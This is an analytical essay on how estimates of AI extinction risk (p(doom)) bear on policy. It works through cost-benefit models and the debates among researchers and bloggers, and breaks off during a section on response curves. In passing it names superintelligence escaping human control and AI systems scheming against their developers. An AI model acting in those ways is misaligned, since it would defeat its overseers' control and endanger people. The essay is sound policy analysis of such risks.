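# Why a small and a large probability of extinction from AI can justify similar policies

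## What an extinction probability can refer to

Some people who study artificial intelligence think it could cause human extinction. They mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Such a system might pursue aims that conflict with human survival, and people might no longer be able to stop it. Many who discuss this danger express its probability as a percentage called p(doom), for "probability of doom". In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was to give one's name and p(doom).

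Governments and companies have to choose among policies such as paying for research on keeping AI systems under control, requiring tests before release, slowing development down, or agreeing to stop it. A person's estimate of the probability of extinction often does not predict how drastic a policy they support. People who say 5% sometimes back the same policies as people who say 50%, and people who give the same number sometimes back opposite ones. This is largely because the percentages do not all measure the same thing, and the kind quoted most often is a poor guide to what a policy would achieve.

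An extinction probability, or p(doom), is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction, but many speakers also count outcomes in which people survive and permanently lose control of their future. The time span also varies. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several quantities that go by the name, including the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that humanity dies shortly after someone builds superintelligence. A person could consistently give very different probabilities for these.

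A less obvious ambiguity is how much a stated probability assumes people will do about the danger. The chance of extinction depends on how much safety effort governments, companies and researchers make, including technical research, testing, regulation and agreements to slow down. A stated probability may describe a world without further effort, a world with it, or an average over both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for some two decades, dislikes the habit of trading these numbers partly for this reason. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he writes that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of doom given a particular course of action. He also objects that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the problem. The post itself suggests that speakers should at least separate the risk of building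 superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from their all-things-considered risk.

### Four quantities

The *no-effort risk* is the probability of extinction if nobody makes any safety effort beyond a stated level. The *with-effort risk* is the probability of extinction if the relevant people carry out a stated safety effort or policy. A policy's *risk reduction* is the no-effort risk minus the with-effort risk, in percentage points. The *overall forecast* is the average of the risks under each possible policy, weighted by how likely each policy is.

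Policy analysts outside AI have long worked with the first three of these under other names. They compare a policy with a baseline, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (2017) defines as the "best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action". In later guidance, the EPA (2024) describes the ideal analysis as a comparison between the whole economy with the regulation and without it, and takes the differences as the regulation's effects. The UK government's manual for officials, *The Green Book* (2026), likewise describes appraisal as assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options. None of this guidance starts from a forecast of how bad the world will probably be once everyone has decided what to do.

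An overall forecast answers exactly that question. With any number of possible policies, it is a sum:

overall forecast = (probability of policy 1 × risk under policy 1) + (probability of policy 2 × risk under policy 2) + …

Suppose that governments may do nothing, require safety tests, or require tests and also agree to pause development. An analyst puts the risk of extinction at 40%, 15% and 4% in these three cases, and gives the cases probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The overall forecast is the weighted average, 8 + 7.5 + 1.2, or 16.7%, although none of the three policies produces that risk. The forecast would be useful to someone who had to bet on the outcome and could not affect it. A government deciding on a pause needs to compare the risks under different policies, and the reduction depends on the baseline. If tests are already in force, adding the pause lowers the risk from 15%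 to 4%, or by 11 points. Compared with doing nothing, tests and a pause together lower it by 36 points.

The word "marginal" can be confusing here because it has two established meanings. In statistics, a marginal probability is a probability averaged over all the conditions that might hold. The name comes from tables of joint probabilities. If a table has a row for each policy and a column for each outcome, the total probability of extinction appears in the margin. The overall forecast of 16.7% is a marginal probability in this sense, and it is what a statistician means by "marginal risk". In economics, the marginal effect of something is the effect of one more unit of it. An economist who asks about risk "at the margin" wants to know how far the risk would fall if someone added one more researcher, month of testing or million dollars to the safety effort already under way. The answer depends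 on the response curve, which is the way the risk falls as effort rises.

### Four advisers

With only two possibilities, making the effort and not making it, the sum simplifies to

overall forecast = no-effort risk − (probability of the effort × risk reduction).

Suppose two government advisers, Anna and Boris, agree about the technology but disagree about politics. Both think the risk of extinction is 40% without a certain safety effort and 4% with it. Anna thinks the effort has a 90% chance of happening, so her forecast is 40 − 0.9 × 36, or 7.6%. Boris gives it only a 10% chance, so his forecast is 40 − 0.1 × 36, or 36.4%. If a journalist asked each of them for a p(doom), Anna would sound like a moderate and Boris like an alarmist. Yet both believe the effort would reduce the risk by 36 points, so neither has reason to value it more than the other does.

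Two other advisers, Clara and David, both forecast 10%. Clara thinks that safety effort is useless and that the risk from building AI is 10% with or without it. David thinks that the risk is 50% without the effort and 5% with it. He expects the effort with a probability of 8/9, so his forecast is 50 − (8/9) × 45, which is also 10%. They would give the same answer on a survey, even though Clara thinks that money spent on the effort is wasted and David thinks that the effort removes nine tenths of the risk.

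| Adviser | No-effort risk | With-effort risk | Probability of the effort | Overall forecast | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 4% | 90% | 7.6% | 36 points |
| Boris | 40% | 4% | 10% | 36.4% | 36 points |
| Clara | 10% | 10% | any | 10% | 0 points |
| David | 50% | 5% | 8/9 | 10% | 45 points |

David could also truthfully give three different answers without changing his mind: 50% for a world that neglects the problem, 5% for a world that deals with it, and 10% as an average over both. A newspaper could therefore report estimates of 5% and 50% from two people who share all of David's beliefs and agree on every policy.

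A listener can learn very little from a forecast alone. Someone who says "10%" might think that the no-effort risk is 100%, that the effort would remove the danger entirely, and that the effort has a 90% chance of happening. To work out how much the speaker thinks the effort would reduce the risk, the listener also needs the speaker's no-effort risk and probability that the effort will happen, and people seldom volunteer either. A commenter on *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* made a similar point by splitting p(doom) into how likely humanity is to survive if it does nothing about the risk and how far sustained effort can reduce that risk.

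A listener can also make the opposite mistake and take a no-effort risk for a forecast. A commenter replying to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* objects to asking about superintelligence built with present techniques, because its builders will use the techniques of their own time. The answer could greatly overstate the danger, and other people would quote it as a prediction for the current path. The commenter accepts conditional questions in general, but the percentage becomes misleading when someone repeats it without the condition.

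### From a probability to a decision

The standard way to use a probability in a decision is to multiply it by the value of the outcome. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain this method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, then argue against using it for existential risk from AI. In their account, a decision-maker treats an outcome with value U and a 10% chance of occurring as a certain outcome worth 0.1 × U, adds up these values for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

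Applied to a safety policy, the method gives a simple rule. Let the value at stake be how much better survival is than extinction, in the same units as the policy's cost. Without the policy, the expected loss is the no-effort risk times the value at stake. With it, the expected loss is the with-effort risk times the value at stake, plus the cost of the policy. The policy is worth adopting when the second total is smaller, that is, when

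risk reduction × value at stake > cost of the policy.

For Anna and Boris, the effort is worth any cost up to 36% of the value at stake. For David the limit is 45%, and for Clara it is zero. The rule uses neither the overall forecast nor the probability that the effort will happen. A minister choosing whether to fund a programme does not need an estimate of how likely she is to fund it. Once she has chosen, the forecast equals either the no-effort risk or the with-effort risk.

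The probability that the effort is made does matter to people who can influence that choice but not make it. If a campaign raises that probability by one percentage point, it lowers both Anna's and Boris's forecasts by 0.36 of a point. They might still disagree about campaigning, since Anna may think that the effort will happen anyway and that a campaign would hardly change its probability. But that would be a disagreement about politics, and anyone who took their different forecasts to mean that they disagree about how dangerous AI is would be mistaken.

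The level of risk affects the rule in one way, which is that a policy cannot remove more than the no-effort risk. Someone who believes that the no-effort risk is one in a million will find few policies worth a large sacrifice, whatever share of that risk they would remove. Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student working on models of AI risk, made a similar point when he told Marcus that "p(doom)" matters only as it relates to specific decisions, and that people with a higher *default* p(doom) will accept larger sacrifices to reduce it. The word "default" is important because the no-effort risk, unlike a forecast, limits how much risk a policy can remove. For example, David's forecast is 10%, but the effort he recommends removes 45 percentage points.

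Clara's position also shows that the rule applies to one policy at a time. She rejects the safety effort because it achieves nothing, but she might want governments to ban AI, since not building it is the only thing that would lower her 10%. Or she might decide that the benefits of AI justify a 10% risk. Her forecast does not determine which she will choose. David has the same forecast and may want to build AI with the safety effort in place.

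The rule also requires an estimate of how much the policy itself reduces the risk, which can differ from how much lower the risk is in worlds with the policy than in worlds without it. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he settled on a p(doom) of 20% before he considered a pause in AI development realistic. He now gives a well-designed pause between the United States and China a 40% chance, and notes that he should perhaps lower his p(doom) to 12%, the weighted sum if the risk is 20% without a pause and zero with one. He does not lower it, because he argues that pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer, for example because AI arrives later and gives more warnings. He also expects a pause mostly to delay the danger, perhaps for centuries, and delay alone does not reduce p(doom).

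An invented case shows how large the first of these effects can be. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the risk is 5% if it is easy and 35% if it is hard. A pause makes no difference to the risk, but governments agree on one with a probability of 60% in the easy case and 20% in the hard case. The risk is then 12.5% in worlds with a pause and 25% in worlds without one. An analyst who subtracted one from the other would conclude that the pause lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points, although by assumption it has no effect. A proper comparison is between the same world with and without the policy. The example of Anna, Boris and David avoids this problem only because it assumes that the chance of the effort does not depend on how dangerous AI is.

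### Why a low forecast cannot justify dropping the effort behind it

Suppose a finance minister hears Anna's forecast of 7.6%, decides that the danger is modest, and cancels the safety programme to save money. The risk is now 40%, since Anna's forecast was low because she expected the programme to go ahead. The minister has inconsistently used an estimate that assumes the programme as a reason to cancel it.

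A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives a clearer example. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, people would probably try to divert it. An estimate of the extinction risk from asteroids would be lower if it took this response into account, and about zero if the response were certain to succeed. People would still need to divert the asteroid, because the risk would rise again if they decided not to.

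A low forecast can support cutting a programme if the forecaster thinks the risk would be low even with no effort, for example because they think AI is harmless whatever anyone does. A low forecast can also limit how much additional effort could achieve. If the effort is certain to go ahead and leaves a risk of 4%, further effort can reduce the risk by at most 4 percentage points. Anyone using a low forecast to argue for less effort therefore first needs to find out how much effort the forecaster assumed.

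The same mistake can also make people too pessimistic. A listener could conclude from Boris's 36.4% that humanity is probably in serious trouble and that there is little point in trying, even though Boris thinks the effort would remove nine tenths of the risk. Michael Nielsen (2023) writes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that "probability of doom" began to frustrate him when he kept hearing people at AI companies use the phrase fatalistically, as if their own choices could not change the outcome. In remarks that Marcus quotes, Katja Grace, a researcher who once calculated an overall probability of 19%, said that people could change several of the inputs to her calculation by acting differently.

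The reader who offered the asteroid example also doubted that it carries over to AI. Asteroids have an obvious baseline because they move without human help. Climate change has a fairly clear one too, since firms and households have no reason to cut emissions without incentives. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a product that customers want. The reader therefore considers a world of growing capabilities and no safety work unrealistic, and concludes that probabilities are useless for AI risk.

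The objection is a good one against "no safety effort" taken literally, but it is weaker against a comparison of two stated levels of effort, so the definition of no-effort risk refers to effort *beyond* a stated level. Alexander, for instance, gives one probability for a world in which companies pursue safety only as far as normal commercial incentives encourage them to, and a lower one for the present level of effort. Neither probability is for a world without safety work, and the difference between them still matters for policy. However, people disagree about how much safety work commercial incentives would produce, so two analysts can use the same words for their baseline and mean quite different worlds.

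### Four views on how the probability should bear on policy

People who accept these distinctions can still disagree about how much weight the extinction probability deserves. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that any probability above about 1% already makes AI the most important existential risk, so finding the exact figure would change priorities very little. Another view, close to Yudkowsky's demand for "action-conditional doom", is that only the risk reduction matters and the level is a distraction. Others think the level is decisive for the largest choice, whether to build advanced AI, which depends on whether the risk is above or below a break-even risk, the extinction probability at which building and not building are equally good. And some think nobody can estimate the probability well enough to base policy on it. Narayanan and Kapoor want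 governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risks, and Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) recommends tools for handling uncertainty that do not require a probability.

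## The case that any risk above about one percent calls for the same response

If a 1% chance of extinction from AI is enough to make the problem urgent, then whether the figure is 5% or 50% hardly affects what anyone should do. The blogger harsimony defends this position in *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*. Harsimony thinks that nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers each have less than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse. A 1% chance from AI this century would therefore make AI the top priority, and even a 99% chance couldn't rank it higher. Harsimony also thinks that people working on AI safety should quickly try as many approaches as they can, whichever figure is right, and challenges readers to name a project that they would firmly exclude if the probability were 1–10% but include if it were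 90–99%.

One commenter compares humanity to someone in a car with failed brakes, rolling down a steep road towards a cliff. Whether the driver has one minute or ten days matters a great deal, because it determines what is worth trying. The chance of dying in the fall matters only as a reason to act, and any chance large enough to worry about is reason enough.

### Saturation

The post gives little argument for its claim about strategy, but weighing a policy's risk reduction against its cost provides one. Suppose a policy removes a fifth of the risk. If the no-effort risk is 5%, the policy lowers it to 4%, a reduction of 1 percentage point. If the no-effort risk is 50%, the policy lowers it to 40%, a reduction of 10 points. The benefit is ten times larger at 50%, but if a 1-point reduction is already worth more than the policy costs, a government should adopt it in both cases. This effect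 is *saturation*: once the risk is high enough for a policy to be worth its cost, a higher risk doesn't change the decision.

The level of risk above which the response stays the same depends on the price of the policy. US regulators value safety using the value of a statistical life, which is inferred from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they spend $10 million and can expect to save one life. US agencies use a value of about $10 million. At that value, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

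A policy that removes a fifth of the risk and costs $20,000 per person therefore passes at any no-effort risk above 1%, since a fifth of 1% of $10 million is $20,000. If it costs only $1,000 per person, it passes at any risk above 0.05%. But if it costs $500,000 per person, spread over many years, it passes at 50% and fails at 5%. So the saturation argument is strong when a policy is cheap but weak when it is very expensive. The arithmetic also becomes less reliable as the sums grow, because few people could pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance of death, regardless of what they pay to avoid tiny risks.

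### Counting only people now alive

The case for acting on a small probability of extinction does not depend on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, though many arguments for reducing existential risk do. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) offers what he calls an "ultra-minimal" version. He argues that superintelligence is possible in principle and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. Nor can anyone be confident that humanity would survive it for long. He concludes that the danger warrants urgent research and precautions, because people should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of control.

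The 1% in this argument is the chance of building "technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive", and the chance of extinction could be much lower. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of killing everyone once it arrives, the risk of extinction is 0.1%. Chappell can start from such a low figure because his conclusion is modest. In a footnote he leaves open what form the response should take, and says he is addressing people who think AI safety is not worth discussing at all. On his argument, someone who puts the chance at 1% has the same reason to take the problem seriously as someone who puts it at 50%, but they can still disagree about how much to spend and whether to stop building AI.

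Shulman and Thornley propose a more definite budget in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They think that democratic governments cannot base policy on the value of far-future generations, because many voters do not share that concern and because it would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people today for minuscule reductions in risk. They instead apply standard cost-benefit analysis to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people.

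Their estimate of the danger starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Treating these as independent gives at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

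Shulman and Thornley then propose a set of measures that includes vaccine prototypes, protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the government pays every cost at the start, receives the whole benefit at the end of the decade, and discounts it at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

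Shulman and Thornley write that estimates of risk "need not be perfectly accurate", because it is often enough for the risks to exceed some low value. Their AI programme costs at most $10 billion, so on their most cautious valuation it pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. That is about one part in 650 of the risk from AI if that risk is 1% over the decade, and one part in 32,000 if it is 50%. Whether the risk is 5% or 50% therefore has almost no bearing on whether to fund a programme this cheap.

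The weak point in the calculation is the size of the risk reduction. Shulman and Thornley do not derive the 0.1 percentage points from evidence about particular measures. They ask readers to imagine many possible versions of the present world and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one version in a thousand. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

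### Jones's model of how much to spend

A cheap programme can be justified at almost any level of risk, but governments also have to decide how large a programme to fund. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. People in the United States cut back economic activity in response and lost nearly 4% of GDP. If AI poses at least as large a risk, he suggests, comparable spending may be worthwhile. If the danger arrives within 10 to 20 years, paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk comes to 5–10% of income per year, before adjusting for how effective the spending is.

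The model behind the paper has one representative person, who divides income between consumption today and mitigation, meaning spending that lowers the risk of extinction. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person either dies then or goes on to enjoy the rest of a normal life. Writing c for consumption, x for mitigation spending and δ(x) for the risk that remains after spending x, the person chooses x to maximise

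u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where c and x add up to income, u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption gives, V is the value of the rest of the person's life and β discounts it because it lies in the future. More spending makes the present poorer and the future more likely. The best choice is the point at which the last dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival that the same dollar would buy.

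Jones rearranges this condition into a formula for s, the share of income that should go to mitigation:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption per person, which was about $56,000 in 2023, so a value of $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. Jones first uses deliberately low figures, with a risk of 1% that falls by only 0.01% when spending rises by 1%. The product is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, which is enough to justify spending nearly 2% of GDP.

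Effectiveness and remaining risk both change as spending grows, so a full solution needs a formula for the risk. In Jones's formula, unlimited spending could remove only part of the danger, and each extra dollar removes less than the one before. He then chooses baseline values and, because they are so uncertain, a range around each of them:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
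| No-effort risk over the period | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones also assumes that people value an extra dollar more when they consume less, so that halving their consumption makes the next dollar worth four times as much. He discounts the future by about 1% a year and, in the baseline, gives no weight to future generations.

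With these values, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. This removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. The optimal share is 8.3% if the no-effort risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. So a fourfold increase in risk raises optimal spending less than threefold, and even 8.3% is far above what anyone now spends.

The other assumptions matter about as much as the level of risk. If unlimited spending could remove only a fifth of the danger, the optimal share would drop from 15.8% to 5.9%. If instead spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable part, the share would drop from 15.8% to 7.2%. If we place a modest value on one future generation of the same size as the present one, the share rises to 29.5%.

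Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing values at random from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and exactly zero in 33.1%. The zeros came from runs in which the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones let the no-effort risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and optimal spending was still zero in 12.8% of the runs.

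In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the recommended spending at at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones, who is not a "doomer", said that a 1% risk is enough to justify "economically large and meaningful" measures, so people need not believe in a 90% risk before they act.

### What the model implies for larger risks

Jones's range of risks stops well short of the disagreement between 5% and 50%, but anyone can solve his equation for higher values. With his baseline assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend, x, satisfies

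e^(6.93x) = 423 × d × (1 − x)²,

where d is the no-effort risk. The 6.93 comes from the assumed effectiveness of spending over ten years, and the 423 combines this effectiveness with the removable share of the risk and the value of life. Jones reduces the value of life by a quarter before using it, because an average person will have fewer years left when the danger arrives.

In the table below, the figures for 0.5%, 1% and 2% in the middle column match Jones's published results. The rest of the table comes from a separate calculation that is not in his paper.

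| No-effort risk | Optimal share of GDP, Jones's equation | Optimal share of GDP, counting the full ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 32.6% |
| 90% | 59.6% | 38.5% |

In the middle column, spending is zero when the risk is below about 0.24%, rises steeply until the risk reaches a few percent, and then flattens. When the risk increases tenfold, from 5% to 50%, spending increases only about 1.7 times.

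Spending rises more slowly as risk increases, partly because each extra dollar buys less safety. In the model, spending another 10% of GDP throughout the decade halves the remaining removable risk. If the no-effort risk doubles, returning the removable part to its previous level takes one more halving, which costs another 10 percentage points of GDP however high the risk already is. Going from a 5% to a 50% risk takes a little over three doublings, which alone would add about 33 points to spending. Spending rises by only about 22 points because consumption also becomes scarcer. Someone who gives up 54.5% of their income values the next dollar of consumption nearly five times as much as someone who gives up nothing.

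The sizes of the budgets in the middle column are doubtful, however, because the calculation appears to mix its units. At a no-effort risk of 1%, Jones estimates that eliminating all of the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs nearly 160% of one year's GDP and eliminates only two thirds of that risk. The equation expresses spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, so it counts ten years of sacrifice as one.

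The last column of the table corrects this by dividing the 423 by ten. Spending follows the same pattern but starts at a no-effort risk of about 2.4%, ten times higher than before. Someone who puts that risk at 50% should now spend about four times as much as someone who puts it at 5%. The averages from the simulations would also fall, since they use the same equation.

A 1% risk can still justify substantial spending if each dollar reduces the risk more than Jones assumes. In his baseline, spending a whole year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk. Shulman and Thornley expect about 1.3% of a year's GDP to remove roughly a twentieth of the risk they consider, although most of that money goes to preventing pandemics. That is more than 20 times the risk reduction per dollar that Jones assumes even for the first dollars spent. The case for the same response at any risk above 1% is therefore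 good for inexpensive measures that work well, but the size of the risk still matters for budgets as large as a tenth of GDP.

### Small risks and ineffective effort

Everyone in this debate accepts that some risks are too small to justify much spending, but it is easy to misjudge whether a given estimate is that small. The 1% in harsimony's post covers this century, while the 1% in Jones's baseline covers about ten years. A 1% risk spread evenly over a century is only about 0.1% per decade, and at that level the best amount to spend is zero under both versions of the equation. Someone who expects most of the century's danger to come in the next decade, or who gives weight to future generations, would reach a different answer.

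A commenter called Dagon raised a similar problem in reply to the post. Dagon agreed that precision beyond the nearest power of ten probably does not matter, but pointed out that people do not agree even on that. They disagree about whether the risk is 1% in the next 10 years or the next 80, and whether it is well above 1% or closer to 0.1%. harsimony accepted "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" as a better statement of the claim, which is a real concession because 5% and 50% are a power of ten apart.

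Dagon also asked why other dangers should fall below 1%. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 3% over the next century, so a 1% risk from AI would not be the largest existential risk on his figures, though his own 10% estimate for AI would be. Dagon added that working on the largest risk may not be the best use of money, because a donor has to multiply the risk by the change that the donation can make. harsimony agreed with this too, and knew of no work that estimated how much different projects would reduce the danger.

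Differences in effectiveness can cancel out differences in risk. In Jones's equation, the no-effort risk affects spending only when multiplied by the share of it that spending could remove. If that share is a tenth instead of a half, someone who puts the risk at 1% should spend nothing, someone at 5% should spend 15.8% of GDP, and someone at 50% should spend 39.5%. (With the correction for units, the first two figures are zero and the third is 15.8%.) These responses are much further apart than the ones in the table. But someone who thinks the risk is 50% and that spending can remove only a hundredth of it should spend exactly as much as someone who thinks the risk is 1% and that spending can remove half.

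This second combination is realistic, since many people who give high probabilities do so because they think the technical problem is very hard. Such a pessimist might reasonably want a smaller research budget than a moderate does.

Some sceptics who give a low probability also think that effort achieves little. In a reply to Chappell, a commenter called fergusq put the chance of superintelligence in any one decade far below 1%, but argued that AI safety would be a poor cause to support even at 1%. fergusq's reasons were that companies, universities and governments already work on it, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not yet exist. Chappell defended his probability but said he did not know enough about AI safety research to judge whether it works. His argument needs an answer to that question, although a high-stakes danger can still be a reason to fund research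 into whether anything would work.

### Equal budgets and different policies

The most forceful reply to the post came from a commenter who works on setting priorities among risks. He reported the "opposite" experience and would happily take robust, widely credible estimates of the risk over billions of dollars to reduce it. Mo Putera's later forum question, *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, identifies him as Carl Shulman, who also co-wrote the cost-benefit chapter.

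Shulman's two positions are compatible because they concern different decisions. A rough estimate of the risk is enough to show that cheap precautions are worth funding. His reply to the post is about how to divide budgets between causes and, more importantly, about actions that could help or harm depending on the risk. For example, a government might race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, because it fears what a rival would do with it. Racing makes the rival less likely to get there first, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophic accident. Whether a government should race depends on which danger is greater, and so does how long a company should delay for safety testing.

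In response, harsimony argued that everyone involved in AI, from researchers to governments, would ideally take great care even if the risk were only 1%, so a more exact figure would be unnecessary. But a government that fears a rival may think caution is dangerous too, and then it has to compare the two risks. Shulman also asked for estimates that are *broadly credible*, which would be valuable partly because they could persuade people who now give very different figures. harsimony conceded a similar point, that the probability has a "promotional role" in drawing people to the problem.

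Putera was not fully satisfied with either side. He wanted explicit thresholds, and made up an example in which a risk below 2% would justify racing with less concern for accidents, a risk above 10% would rule racing out, and a risk in between would make racing a last resort. He found no such thresholds in Shulman's reply. He also noticed a case that supports harsimony. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had raised his own estimate from about 5% to over 10%, and Putera could not tell whether this changed any of his recommendations. Carlsmith's main conclusion, that the risk is disturbingly large, would have been true at either figure.

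The replies to the post also include a partial answer to harsimony's challenge to name a project that depends on the probability. They quote Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, on how funders should respond to the difficulty of making AI safe. If there were good arguments that it is very hard and requires "heroic coordination", he would want funders to spread those arguments and press for cooperation. If there were good arguments that it is easier, they could instead help the countries, companies or people most likely to make wise decisions to move *faster*. He thinks either strategy could use a huge amount of money and talent. Two funders could therefore spend the same sum for the sake of safety, one trying to slow AI development and the other trying to speed up part of it. Difficulty is only one of the things that determine the extinction probability,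 but a funder who changes their mind about it will usually change their probability estimate too.

Jones's model cannot represent this kind of disagreement, because it assumes that people will build AI and covers only how much to spend on making it safer. In an earlier paper, he examined whether the growth that AI might bring is worth the risk. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions this separation of the two issues in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides. The slides are dated 2023, apparently by mistake, since they discuss the 2025 paper. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how AI develops. For example, a rule might delay a release until a company has tested its system. The main drawback of such a rule may be the delay, which would not appear in any safety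 budget.

Lashkari calls the paper "admirably bold" but doubts that Covid-19 is a close parallel. The deaths were clear and the costs of preventing them were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less obvious what spending on it would achieve. He suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends and damages are easier to predict, and the United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on limiting and preventing them. By that standard, even the 1% of GDP that Jones treats as a minimum would be a very large commitment. In his slides, Lashkari puts all US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so spending Jones's minimum on AI safety would roughly match it.

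## The case that only the reduction in risk matters

If the right size for a safety budget depends on what the money achieves, it may be better to estimate that directly and leave out the probability of extinction. This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's demand for "action-conditional doom". According to a comment on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, the numbers worth discussing are mostly probabilities of a bad outcome given certain facts about the technology and a certain strategy for reducing the risk. Another comment gives the example of the risk if AI systems turn out to be scheming (secretly working against their developers) and the leading company has a three-year lead over its rivals.

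### Yudkowsky's replacement question

Yudkowsky proposed that people stop giving each other percentages and instead state the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction". The answers can be much more informative than a number. One commenter, who thinks nobody could ever reliably control a superintelligence, gave two answers. If building AGI takes far larger models than today's, the minimum policy is a permanent worldwide halt, which China and the United States would enforce together. If it takes only a few published insights and a training run costing less than $50 million, perhaps no policy would work. Nobody could have learned from this person's high p(doom) alone that the cost of training matters so much.

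The question itself is flawed because it treats extinction as something a policy either prevents or doesn't, when any real policy leaves some risk. A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky meant a policy that leaves a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction. Others suggested readings such as a risk no higher than that of nuclear war, or one low enough that preventing extinction would no longer be civilisation's top priority. Somebody recalled Yudkowsky saying he would take any solution with a risk of 50% or less, but could not find the source. These standards could require very different policies.

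One reply called the objection pedantic. If someone asks how to fix a door, nobody insists on saying that a new hinge will only probably fix it. But fixing doors is much easier than predicting the future. Another commenter imagined asking, in 1875, 1920 or 1945, for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. It would have been more useful to ask which policies best support peace between the two countries, and how.

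The word "minimum" is also a problem because several policies may each be too weak alone but sufficient together. A package of policies is also a policy, as one commenter pointed out, so Yudkowsky's question still has an answer in such cases, but that answer doesn't show how much each part contributes. In the earlier example of safety tests and a pause, the risk was 40% with neither, 15% with tests alone and 4% with both. If "prevent extinction" means a risk below 5%, the only answer is both. But tests alone provide 25 of the 36 percentage points of reduction, so a government that cannot get agreement on a pause should still want them.

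It also matters whose policy is in question, because a treaty, a rule from US regulators, a change of practice at the leading AI companies and a decision by one charitable funder can achieve very different things.

### Three response curves

A more general question is how much each policy would lower the risk. People who start from different risks can agree that an effort is effective and still expect different reductions from it, because "equally effective" has at least three meanings. If p is the risk before the effort, they are:

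- a fixed cut in percentage points: new risk = p − a
- a proportional cut: new risk = (1 − r) × p
- a fixed shift in log odds: new odds = old odds × e^(−k)

Here a, r and k measure the strength of the effort. The odds of extinction are its probability divided by the probability of survival, so a risk of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by e^(−k) subtracts k from the log odds.

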